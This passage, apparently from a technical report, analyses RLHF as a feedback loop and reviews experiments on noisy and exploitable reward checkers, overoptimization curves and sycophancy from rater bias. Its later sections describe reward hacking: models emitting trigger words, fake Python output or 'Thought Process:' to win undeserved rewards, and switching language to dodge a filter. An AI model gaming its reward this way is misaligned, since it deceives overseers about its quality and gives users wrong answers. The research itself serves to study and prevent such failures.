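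Sycophancy is a harder case because more data does not remove the raters' preference for agreement. In the earlier example, raters chose the agreeing response in 62% of mixed pairs, which gave it a lead of half a point. Increasing the number of such comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error of that rate from 1.5 percentage points to 0.15. The estimate stays centred on 62%, so the reward model learns the same half-point lead more precisely. A developer who raised β because the dataset was larger would make the model more sycophantic.

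## Which control results carry over to model training

Raters' bias can pass into a language model, much as a biased thermometer in a thermostat shifts the temperature of a room. But the theorems of control theory have conditions that model training may not meet. The identity S + T = 1 holds exactly for a simple version of RLHF. Bode's integral and the limits on delay hold only if developers repeat the training in certain ways. Newer results cover nonlinear systems and learned controllers, but applying them to human ratings would require further assumptions.

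### S + T = 1 in a single training run

As an illustration rather than a published result, suppose that responses differ in one property, such as how cautious they are, and let y be its value. The starting model's responses follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean μ₀ and variance s². The best value is θ, but the raters' favourite value is θ + b, so b is their error. The reward falls with the squared distance from their favourite:

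r̂(y) = −½·(y − θ − b)²

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the starting probabilities by e^(β·r̂). In this case the result is another Gaussian distribution, whose mean is a weighted average of the starting mean and the raters' favourite. Subtracting θ from that mean gives

mean error = (1 − w)·(μ₀ − θ) + w·b,  where w = βs²/(1 + βs²)

Training leaves a share 1 − w of the starting error and adds a share w of the raters' error. These shares are S and T, which sum to one at every correction strength. The product βs² replaces the loop gain L, so training with βs² = 10 leaves one eleventh of the starting error, as Boyd's heater leaves one eleventh of a disturbance.

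Suppose the model has many such properties. The root-mean-square error is 2 for the starting model and 1 for the raters, and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. The mean squared error after correction is then 4(1 − w)² + w². It is 4 without correction, falls to 0.8 at w = 0.8 and rises only to 1 as w approaches 1. Over-correction adds little error because the model ends up copying the raters, whose errors are smaller than the starting model's.

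Worse raters do more damage. If the starting errors had a size of 1 and the raters' errors a size of 2, the best w would be 0.2, and full correction would raise the mean squared error from 1 to 4. Even then, the error would level off at the raters' own, so a collapse in quality would require some further mechanism.

The weight w also depends on s², the variance of a property across the starting model's responses. With β = 4, w is 0.8 for a property with a variance of 1 and 0.04 for one with a variance of 0.01. Training with a single value of β therefore corrects some properties strongly and barely affects others.

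In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for the true reward lost by training on a proxy, for rewards of any shape. The formula contains the exponential of β times the proxy's error, and they conclude that the loss grows exponentially with both β and the error. But in the Gaussian example, the loss levels off at b²/2, even though the proxy's error, b(y − θ) − b²/2, has no upper limit. The loss stays finite here because the formula divides the exponential by its own average.

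These calculations assume that training reaches the exact solution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward achievable at each level of divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-N came close to this limit. DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it, even after an extensive search for good settings. The value of w that a developer calculates from β may therefore differ from the correction that training produces.

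### A reward model that doesn't know where to stop

In the Gaussian example, the reward model gives its highest score to the raters' favourite value. A real reward model learns from a limited range of responses, so it might learn that more caution is better without learning how much is enough.

Suppose the reward model learns only the slope of the reward at the starting mean and extends it in a straight line. Training then moves the mean by βs² times the measured gap and leaves the variance unchanged. With g = βs², the mean error becomes

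(1 − g)·(μ₀ − θ) + g·b

The two shares still add up to one, but g can now exceed 1. When it does, the first share is negative and the model overshoots the raters' favourite. The table shows the mean squared error for both reward models, with starting errors of size 2 and rater errors of size 1.

| Correction, βs² | Reward model knows the favourite value | Reward model knows only the slope |
|---|---|---|
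| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 52 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 337 |
| No limit | 1 | No limit |

The raters make the same errors in both columns, but the reward model extends their judgments differently to responses they have not seen. The identity S + T = 1 holds in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether strong correction is safe.

### Bode's integral needs repeated rounds

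Bode's integral places no limit on a single offline run of RLHF. The integral relates a feedback loop's response to slow disturbances to its response to fast ones. An offline run makes one correction with one fixed reward model, so it has no slow or fast disturbances to trade against each other.

Bode's theorem requires a feedback loop that responds in the same way at all times, and repeating RLHF does not automatically create one. If the KL penalty always refers to the original model and training reaches the exact solution, only the data carry over from one round to the next. If the penalty refers to the latest model, the corrections accumulate. In the Gaussian example with a known favourite, however, each round also narrows the spread of responses, which weakens the next correction. Starting from βs² = 1, the corrections in successive rounds have weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the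 loop does not meet the theorem's requirement. With new ratings in every round, the model ends up averaging all of them equally, which cancels out random errors but makes the model follow a changing target more and more slowly.

The reward model that captures only the slope produces such a loop if developers measure the slope again in each round. The spread stays the same, and every round removes the same fraction g of the measured gap. This is the worked loop from control theory, with g = βs², so everything proved about that loop holds, including the best gain, the full effect of a constant bias and the waterbed effect. For example, if users' needs changed for one round and then changed back, the model would adapt to the change just after it had ended.

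Real updates would come close to these conditions if developers used the same recipe on a fixed schedule, made small changes whose effects were roughly proportional to their size, and had people judge each new version by the same standards. Developers would also need many rounds of updates. A disturbance that repeats every 20 rounds would take 20 months to complete one cycle with monthly updates, but about four days at Cursor's pace of one update every five hours.

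### When late ratings cause instability

Whether delay limits the correction depends on what the late ratings measure. If they show which value the raters like best, they remain useful after the model has changed. If that value moves, a model trained on the ratings follows it late but does not start to oscillate.

If the ratings show only how far an older version was from the target, the model can correct the same error twice. For example, it may shorten its answers again in response to complaints made before an update had already shortened them. With delayed ratings like these, the caps from the worked loop apply to βs². If people rate the previous version, for instance, βs² must stay below 1.

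Other loops can tolerate both noise and delay. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves a guarantee for a controller that updates after each observed loss and is designed to keep the average loss below a target. If the observations contain random errors that average zero, the extra loss allowed for noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. For noise of size 1, this allowance is 0.24 after 100 steps and 0.024 after 10,000, at 95% confidence. A bounded delay adds a term that shrinks faster. But if the errors are known only to be no larger than 1, they could all be in the same direction, and the allowance stays at 1 however many steps the controller takes. The guarantee covers only the average, so low loss in some periods can offset high loss in others.

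### A model that changes its own sensor

The standard feedback equations treat the sensor's error as independent of the system's behaviour. Repeated RLHF can violate this assumption because developers retrain the reward model on responses the language model wrote.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) prove that the full gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest, has two parts. The first is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second accounts for how the model's current responses will change the reward model when it is next retrained. If the reward model overrates a response, the second part acts as a deduction, because new feedback on that response would lower future scores.

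Standard training leaves out the second part. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the language model then exploits the reward model's mistakes, and that retraining on the resulting responses can reinforce those mistakes. In their experiments with small networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Adding an approximation of the missing part prevented the collapse in controlled tests and when they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

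The proof assumes that the reward model has a single best solution and nearly reaches it between updates. It describes what drives this loop and does not set a limit for all possible loops. The deduction corrects mistakes only as measured by the new feedback, so it would not remove a bias that the raters share.

### Floors that hold for any controller

Information theory provides some limits on control that don't require a linear controller, by measuring how unpredictable a disturbance is. In *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, Fang and Zhu (2019) prove one that covers every *causal* controller, meaning every controller that uses only present and past information. This includes neural networks, however they were trained. The controlled system can also be nonlinear.

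Their argument starts from the fact that a correction can depend only on earlier disturbances. It cannot cancel the part of the newest disturbance that those earlier ones do not predict. If h is the entropy of the newest disturbance given all earlier ones, in bits, then

average squared error ≥ 2^(2h) / (2πe)

For independent Gaussian disturbances, the right-hand side is their variance. In the worked loop that variance is 1, so no controller can bring the average squared error below 1. The bound is lower for predictable disturbances. If each disturbance were 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise, with the same total variance of 1, the bound would be 0.19.

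To apply this bound to repeated RLHF, a researcher would have to define a numerical error for each version of the model and show that it equals a correction plus an outside disturbance, such as a shift in what users ask for. The size of the disturbance would have to be independent of the corrections, and the researcher would have to estimate its entropy.

Even then, the bound would leave out the main subject of the dispute, because Fang and Zhu do not represent sensor noise separately. With a noisy sensor, the lowest variance in the worked loop was 2.56, of which their bound accounts for only 1. The bound also gives no reason to expect that stronger correction makes things worse.

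The raters' limitations are central to a different bound. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a rater as a communication channel. What people want passes through their judgment and then through the feedback they give, and each stage can lose information. Suppose the designers want one of M equally likely things, and the feedback carries at most C bits about which one it is. If every wrong guess counts as a complete failure, then

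failure rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With three bits of feedback, any learning method fails at least 60% of the time when there are 1,024 possibilities, and at least 80% of the time when there are about a million.

Cao holds C fixed no matter how many labels the developer collects, so more labels cannot lower the floor. This is reasonable for errors that all raters share, but too pessimistic for independent ones. A comparison that is wrong at random 20% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits. Picking one of 1,024 possibilities takes ten bits, which requires at least 36 such comparisons, and a developer can collect far more than that.

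*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) makes the related prediction that the number of comparisons RLHF needs should grow in proportion to the capacity gap between the AI and the person, but only logarithmically with the accuracy required. The paper describes this as a prediction about the form of the relationship, since nobody can yet calculate the quantities involved for a large language model. Neither bound contains a gain or a delay, because both describe communication rather than a loop that runs over time.

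### Noisy policy gradients

Developers often train language models with policy gradient methods, which estimate from trial runs how a small change to the model would affect its reward. Control engineers use the same methods to tune controllers. In *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022), a learner controls a linear system with unknown equations. The learner can run a fixed number of experiments of fixed length, with a cap on the average energy of its inputs.

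Ziemann and colleagues prove lower bounds on the error of any gradient estimate, however the learner designs the experiments. The error still shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, but it can be very large in some systems. In an unstable system, for example, it grows without limit as the effect of the controller's input approaches zero. When the learner has only a noisy measurement of the system, the same happens if the combined effect of the input on the system and the system on the measurement is weak.

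Stable systems can have this problem too. In one family of stable systems made of many linked parts, each additional part multiplies the lower bound on the error by four, so the learner would need sixteen times as much data to make up for it.

RLHF might face a similar difficulty when raters hardly notice a fault or training hardly changes it. So far this is only a comparison. To prove it, researchers would need to describe mathematically how a model's behaviour responds to updates and how ratings respond to behaviour, then show that the weak links in Ziemann and colleagues' systems also occur there. The result would cover the difficulty of finding the right correction, but not raters who consistently favour the wrong one, because the noise in those systems averages zero.

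### Limits from cell biology

Living cells also control themselves with unreliable signals. In *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010) consider a cell that regulates the number of molecules of one kind. The cell can observe that number only through signal molecules, which appear at random at a rate that depends on it. The researchers place no limits on the rest of the control system, and imagine a "control demon" that remembers every signal molecule ever made and always responds in the best way.

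When the signal rate is proportional to the number of regulated molecules, even with an ideal controller the standard deviation of that number falls no faster than the fourth root of the number of signals rises. Halving it takes at least 16 times as many signals, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 10,000 times as many. Plasmids, small rings of DNA in bacteria, must regulate their own numbers to survive, and some transcribe their control genes tens of thousands of times per cell cycle.

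A person measuring a fixed quantity can reduce error much more than the cell can, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. In the cell, the quantity keeps changing, so old signals become less useful.

The loop in the worked example follows the same fourth-root law when its sensor noise is large. With a disturbance variance of 1 and a noise variance of 10,000, the best linear controller achieves a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 16 times as many independent ratings in each round would cut the noise variance to 625 and the standard deviation to 5. The law could therefore apply to a model that drifts while developers correct it with fresh ratings, but it would not apply to a single run on a fixed dataset. Extra ratings would also stop helping sooner when corrections happen in rounds than they would in the cell, because no controller can remove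 a disturbance before the next round.

Other details of the biological theory have parallels in human feedback. Lestas and colleagues show that if signal molecules appear in bursts, each burst counts as only one signal, much as several raters count as fewer when they share an error. A chain of five signalling steps needs at least 25 times as many events as a single step to control noise equally well. In a simplified model of plasmids, a higher gain suppresses random variation in plasmid numbers but lets in more of the signal's own variation, the same conflict as between S and T.

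Proving that the limit applies to user reactions would require showing that the reactions arrive like signal molecules, as independent random events at a rate set by the model's quality. The exact relationship between rate and quality also matters. Parag and Vinnicombe note that the fourth-root bound is tight when the rate is proportional to the quantity being signalled, but that the corresponding bound for other kinds of signal is loose.

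A newer result adds speed to the trade-off. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, compare a network with feedback to the same network without it. Let V be the variance of its output, κ the lasting change in output for a small change in input, and τ the time the network takes to settle. With the subscript 0 for the network without feedback,

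(V/V₀) · (τ/τ₀) / (κ/κ₀)² > ½

If feedback leaves the sensitivity and the speed unchanged, it can at most halve the variance. Reducing the variance tenfold at the same sensitivity would make the network take more than five times as long to settle. For *gradient* systems, which behave like a ball rolling downhill on a fixed surface, the limit is 1, not ½, so feedback can reduce the variance only by lowering sensitivity or speed.

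Kong and Liu derive the limit of ½ for networks with two components and support it with simulations of networks with ten. They assume small deviations around one steady state and a feedback mechanism that adds no noise. The stricter limit does not clearly apply to RLHF, although ordinary training on a fixed reward is close to a gradient system. The limit depends on a comparison with a network without feedback, which has no clear equivalent in RLHF. The designers' wishes reach the model only through training, so without training its sensitivity κ₀ to them is zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

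### No Bode-type theorem for RLHF yet

Under Bode's integral, a controller that suppresses some errors better must suppress others worse. Nobody appears to have proved a similar theorem that applies to every correction method in RLHF. Nosrati and colleagues describe RLHF as a control loop but don't derive such a limit from that description.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue in *Position* that no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, stay computationally manageable and resist manipulation all at once. This trilemma concerns whose values the system learns and how much computation that takes, and it would remain even if every rater were perfectly consistent. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions including a linear reward, RLHF can use limited feedback to learn policies that work well on new prompts. It warns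 that the stability behind this result would also carry biases in the training data into the deployed model.

A Bode-type theorem would need a sequence of training rounds, a measure of error that means the same thing in every round, and a description of how the raters' mistakes depend on the responses they see. The last requirement is the hardest to meet with mathematics alone, because the result in the Gaussian example levels off or grows without limit depending on how the reward model extends the raters' judgments to new responses.

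## Random and systematic errors in training experiments

Experiments can show how training extends errors in the reward to new responses if researchers know which responses are really good. They rarely know this for advice or essays, but they do for sums and, with enough tests, for computer programs. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers can add errors of a chosen kind to an exact checker's verdicts, train a model on the result, and use the original checker to track true accuracy during training. Several of these experiments leave out the KL penalty, so the number of training steps serves as the correction strength instead.

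### Youden's J and the share of wrong answers

A checker makes a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a right one. *Youden's index* J combines the two:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An exact checker has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. A checker that flips 40% of its verdicts accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If J is negative, the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

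In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use J to predict the course of training under GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. The result, called the *advantage*, determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely.

Let p be the share of the model's answers to one question that are wrong. On average, the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by J, so its advantage is higher by J/σ. Each update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to this lead and to p(1 − p), since the model can learn only from groups that contain both kinds of answer. Converting log-odds back into a share brings in p(1 − p) a second time:

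dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. At J = 0 their share only drifts at random. The size of J affects the speed. When half the answers are wrong, flipping 40% of verdicts makes learning five times slower. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors delay a model but do not change where it ends up, as long as J stays above zero.

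The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used unit tests as the exact checker and flipped verdicts at random. They trained on about 10,000 problems with no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
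|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J. The two runs with J = 0.3 differed because the equation also contains σ. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, a checker that accepts no wrong programs gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. By the equation, learning should start 2.3 times as fast with this checker as with the one that accepts 70% of wrong programs. The experiment could not show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one, because they were still behind when training stopped.

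### How much random error a model tolerates

The best-known evidence for tolerance comes from mathematics. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems, again without a KL penalty. They reversed the reward for every answer to a random 40% of the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for half the questions, as the theory predicts for J = 0.

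Other models are less robust. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, points out that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment with only 30% of rewards flipped. At that rate J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

Part of Qwen's tolerance may come from abilities it had before this training. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, so training seems to have drawn out an ability the model already had. Accuracy later fell because the model went over its reasoning so many times that it ran out of room to answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all their training labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did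 worse on new problems.

MATH-500 scores may also overstate the ability of some Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the surprising gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, mainly to test problems that had leaked into its earlier training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random or incorrect rewards produced at most small and unstable gains.

The claim that noise affects only speed holds less well when training includes a KL penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with such a penalty, random flips lower the accuracy at which training settles, however long it runs, though the model still ends up better than it started. In this analysis, each round sets the odds of a right answer to the starting odds times e^(βJ/σ), where β is the correction strength. For example, if a model starts at 20% accuracy and β = 1,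 accuracy settles at 68% with an exact checker but at only 27% if 40% of verdicts are flipped. Raising β to a little over 5 would bring the noisy case back to 68%, so stronger correction can make up for random error in this example.

According to Gupta and Joshi, flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, depending on the model. Some of this loss may be due to the training setup, which omitted clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change the model. Restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about six percentage points.

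### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random flips give a model nothing to learn, because no feature of a wrong answer makes it more likely to be marked correct. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random flips with errors that depend on the answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can generate endless problems like this and calculate every answer. Training ran for 500 steps, and at each step each model gave four answers to each of 64 new problems.

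The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 further problems. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of them.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
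| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind normal training but ends up close to it, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps in one of the random cases. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stalls. In a collapse, it eventually falls.

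The plateaus result from the way GRPO compares answers. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the models learned to get close, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly everything. If all four answers to a problem earn a reward of 1, none has an advantage over the others, so GRPO does not push the model to be more exact. When the word "Certainly" earned the reward, the models put it at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution and kept the arithmetic they had already learned.

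Models rewarded for using the word "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. They had no way to run the code, so training had rewarded them for abandoning the arithmetic. On the example above, where the right answer is 79.637, one response of this kind gave about −33.05.

Checkers that wrongly rejected answers did far less harm. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

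Egashira and colleagues found the same outcomes with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. A model that had already learned to follow instructions behaved differently. It never wrote "python" during training, so this error had no effect on it, but rewarding approximate answers usually made it collapse.

### Why the initial error rate misled

At the start of training, a checker that accepted any answer containing a rare word made few mistakes, so J was close to 1 and the theory predicted fast learning. For the checker that rejected English, J started near zero, so the theory predicted almost no learning. Both predictions failed because the error rates changed as the models learned to use the rare word and to avoid English.

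A changing error rate does not fully explain the collapse. Suppose that 20% of answers to a question are right and 1% are wrong but contain "python". Both kinds get the full reward, so the exact RLHF solution would keep them in a ratio of 20 to 1, and strong correction would make about 95% of answers right. But a network trained on many questions learns behaviors that carry over from one to the next. The trigger probably has an advantage because writing "python" works on every question, while each sum needs its own arithmetic.

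To find out which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues made 51 more runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have under an exact checker. A negative value means these answers tend to be worse than the rest.

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
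|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but one led to collapse and the other to a plateau. With "reason step by", the model began repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model learned to answer correctly without ever relying on it.

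Training sometimes went worse with a checker that made fewer mistakes. The checker that tolerated approximate answers accepted errors on both sides of the correct answer. When the researchers halved this range, so that the checker accepted errors only above or only below the correct answer, training went worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward probably pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

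The effect also depended on how reliably a trigger worked. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the word. With an exact check once every ten steps, models that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required an exact check every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

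### Checkers with errors of their own

The checkers that developers actually use make their own errors, rather than ones chosen by an experimenter. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers, often because of their format, and accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These figures, which Gupta and Joshi take from work by Cai and colleagues, imply J values of about 0.90 and 0.50. Random errors at either rate would only slow training, but certain text can trigger some judges to accept wrong answers. In an experiment by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, also in the review, a model trained against an AI judge ended up answering only "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases.

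Leaky test suites were much less harmful. MBPP, a public set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 tasks. One copy earned rewards for passing the original tests and the other for passing a newer set with about 105 tests per task. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

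After 400 steps, the copy trained on the leaky tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks, it scored only 0.20 points lower than the other copy, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the drop. The extra reward was undeserved, but it apparently did no harm. Faults in the longer test suite don't account for this result, since an audit confirmed that about 48% of the suspect programs were wrong.

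Training could also have reinforced these mistakes. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the stricter tests, so the entire positive advantage went to suspect code. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed roughly constant, at 14.5% early in training and 15.2% late. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually doesn't help with another, so the model had no general trick to learn. Zhang found similar patterns in two other small models but makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

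A third kind of natural error does less damage than exploitation but more than leaky tests. In a study included in Gupta and Joshi's review, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors depend on the question, so they don't average out as random flips do, but the model cannot get more reward by changing its style.

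Some checkers also do worse when checking stronger models. The review cites measurements by Zhou and colleagues in which a judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from the strongest. It accepted the other 83%, so J would be positive only if it accepted more than 83% of right answers. The measurements compared different models rather than one model during training, so they only suggest what might happen over a long training run.

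Adding more AI judges gives less protection than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a panel of nine AI judges, equivalent to about two independent ones, decided whether one sentence followed from another. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent judges. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, and asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies also share many of their errors. A model trained against a panel of them could therefore find answers that most of the judges wrongly approve.

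Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, and that the worst errors are false positives that the model can find and reproduce. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### From checkers to human raters

The evidence that models tolerate random flips applies less well to RLHF than it first appears. In most of these experiments, the flips are redrawn during training, so a wrong answer rewarded by chance soon stops being rewarded. In RLHF, human raters judge a fixed set of responses, and the reward model trained on their choices gives the same response the same score every time. Any random mistake that other labels don't cancel out becomes a fixed error in that score. More labels reduce these errors, as the work on flipped preference labels shows,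 but the language model can exploit any that remain.

Training a reward model also makes a weak bias more consistent. Egashira and colleagues' models ignored a trigger that worked only half the time. A preference for agreement also affects only some of the raters' choices, but the reward model turns it into a slightly higher score for every response that agrees with the user. Optimization can then amplify that difference.

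Lv and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to RLHF. They trained reward models on human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, stopping at different points so that the models matched 65%, 75% or 85% of new ratings. They then trained a language model with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the language models' answers. The 85% reward model gave a net lead of only four percentage points over the 75% one, but the 65% one led to much worse answers. Human evaluators broadly agreed. Moderate errors were therefore tolerable here too. However, the researchers measured the reward models' accuracy against other people's ratings, so a bias that people share would have counted as accuracy.

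Agreement with the user resembles the trigger phrases in that it is common before training and a model can produce it in response to any prompt that states an opinion. Its conditional advantage depends on whether the user is right. If users are mostly right, agreeing responses are better than average, and triggers with that property led to plateaus in the arithmetic task. On prompts that contain a false belief, agreement is always wrong, and frequent triggers that came only with wrong answers led to collapse. This comparison suggests measuring the effect separately for each kind of prompt, but calculating a conditional advantage requires an exact checker, which rarely exists for advice.

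People may make more varied mistakes than AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human labels on its tasks carry as much information as four to six independent ones, about twice its estimate for the panel of AI judges. But it treats the majority choice of 100 people as the right answer, so its estimate leaves out any mistake that most of them make.

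## Whether quality falls when optimization goes too far

For questions without an exact checker, a large reward model can replace the human raters and define the true reward, as in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues. Researchers call this model the *gold model* and its scores the *gold reward*. *Overoptimization* is the stage when the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls.

### The curves from 2022

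*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, established this design. Their gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

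Two formulas fitted the results, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N:  R = d · (a − c·d)

reinforcement learning:  R = d · (a − c·ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The coefficient a sets the early rate of improvement, and c sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

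For best-of-N, the slope of R is a − 2c·d. If a = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the slope reaches zero at d = 5, so the gold reward peaks at a divergence of 25 nats. The gain falls back to zero at d = 10, or 100 nats, and beyond that the responses are worse than the starting model's.

| Divergence (nats) | Draws N needed | Gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 1.25 |
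| 100 | 10⁴³ or more | 0 |

With these coefficients, nobody would ever draw enough responses to reach the decline, but with a worse proxy they could. If c were three times as large, the gold reward would peak at about 43 draws with a gain of only 0.42, and all of that gain would be lost by about 180,000 draws.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak, with the gain returning to zero at 7.4 times the peak's divergence, compared with four times for best-of-N. But reinforcement learning also diverges far more for the same gain, so divergences in nats aren't directly comparable between the two methods. The methods' gold rewards looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward.

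The researchers connect the two coefficients to the kinds of Goodhart's law described earlier. Regressional Goodhart lowers a, but it could not cause the decline by itself if the noise is independent and normally distributed. They attribute c mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as optimized responses move away from those the proxy was trained on.

Larger proxies postponed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, *a* was nearly the same for every proxy size, while *c* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement that training four times on the same comparisons did not. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward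 peaked at almost the same divergence.

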